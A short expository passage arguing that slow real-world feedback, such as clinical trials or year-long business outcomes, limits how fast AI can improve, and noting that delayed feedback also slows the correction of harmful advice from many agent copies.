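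Waiting for real-world results slows AI progress more where nobody can simulate those results accurately. LM2LM's predictor became worse than chance when it received no new results, and no simulator can yet replace a trial that measures whether patients survive. An AI could therefore become much better at designing learning algorithms or drugs and still be uncertain about which drugs work. It would also be hard to confirm in less than a year that an agent had become better at running a business for a year.

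Slow feedback delays the correction of mistakes, so it has safety drawbacks as well as benefits. If 10,000 copies of an agent each gave ten pieces of advice a day, and a harmful effect took 90 days to appear, they would give nine million pieces of advice before the first complaint could change their reward.
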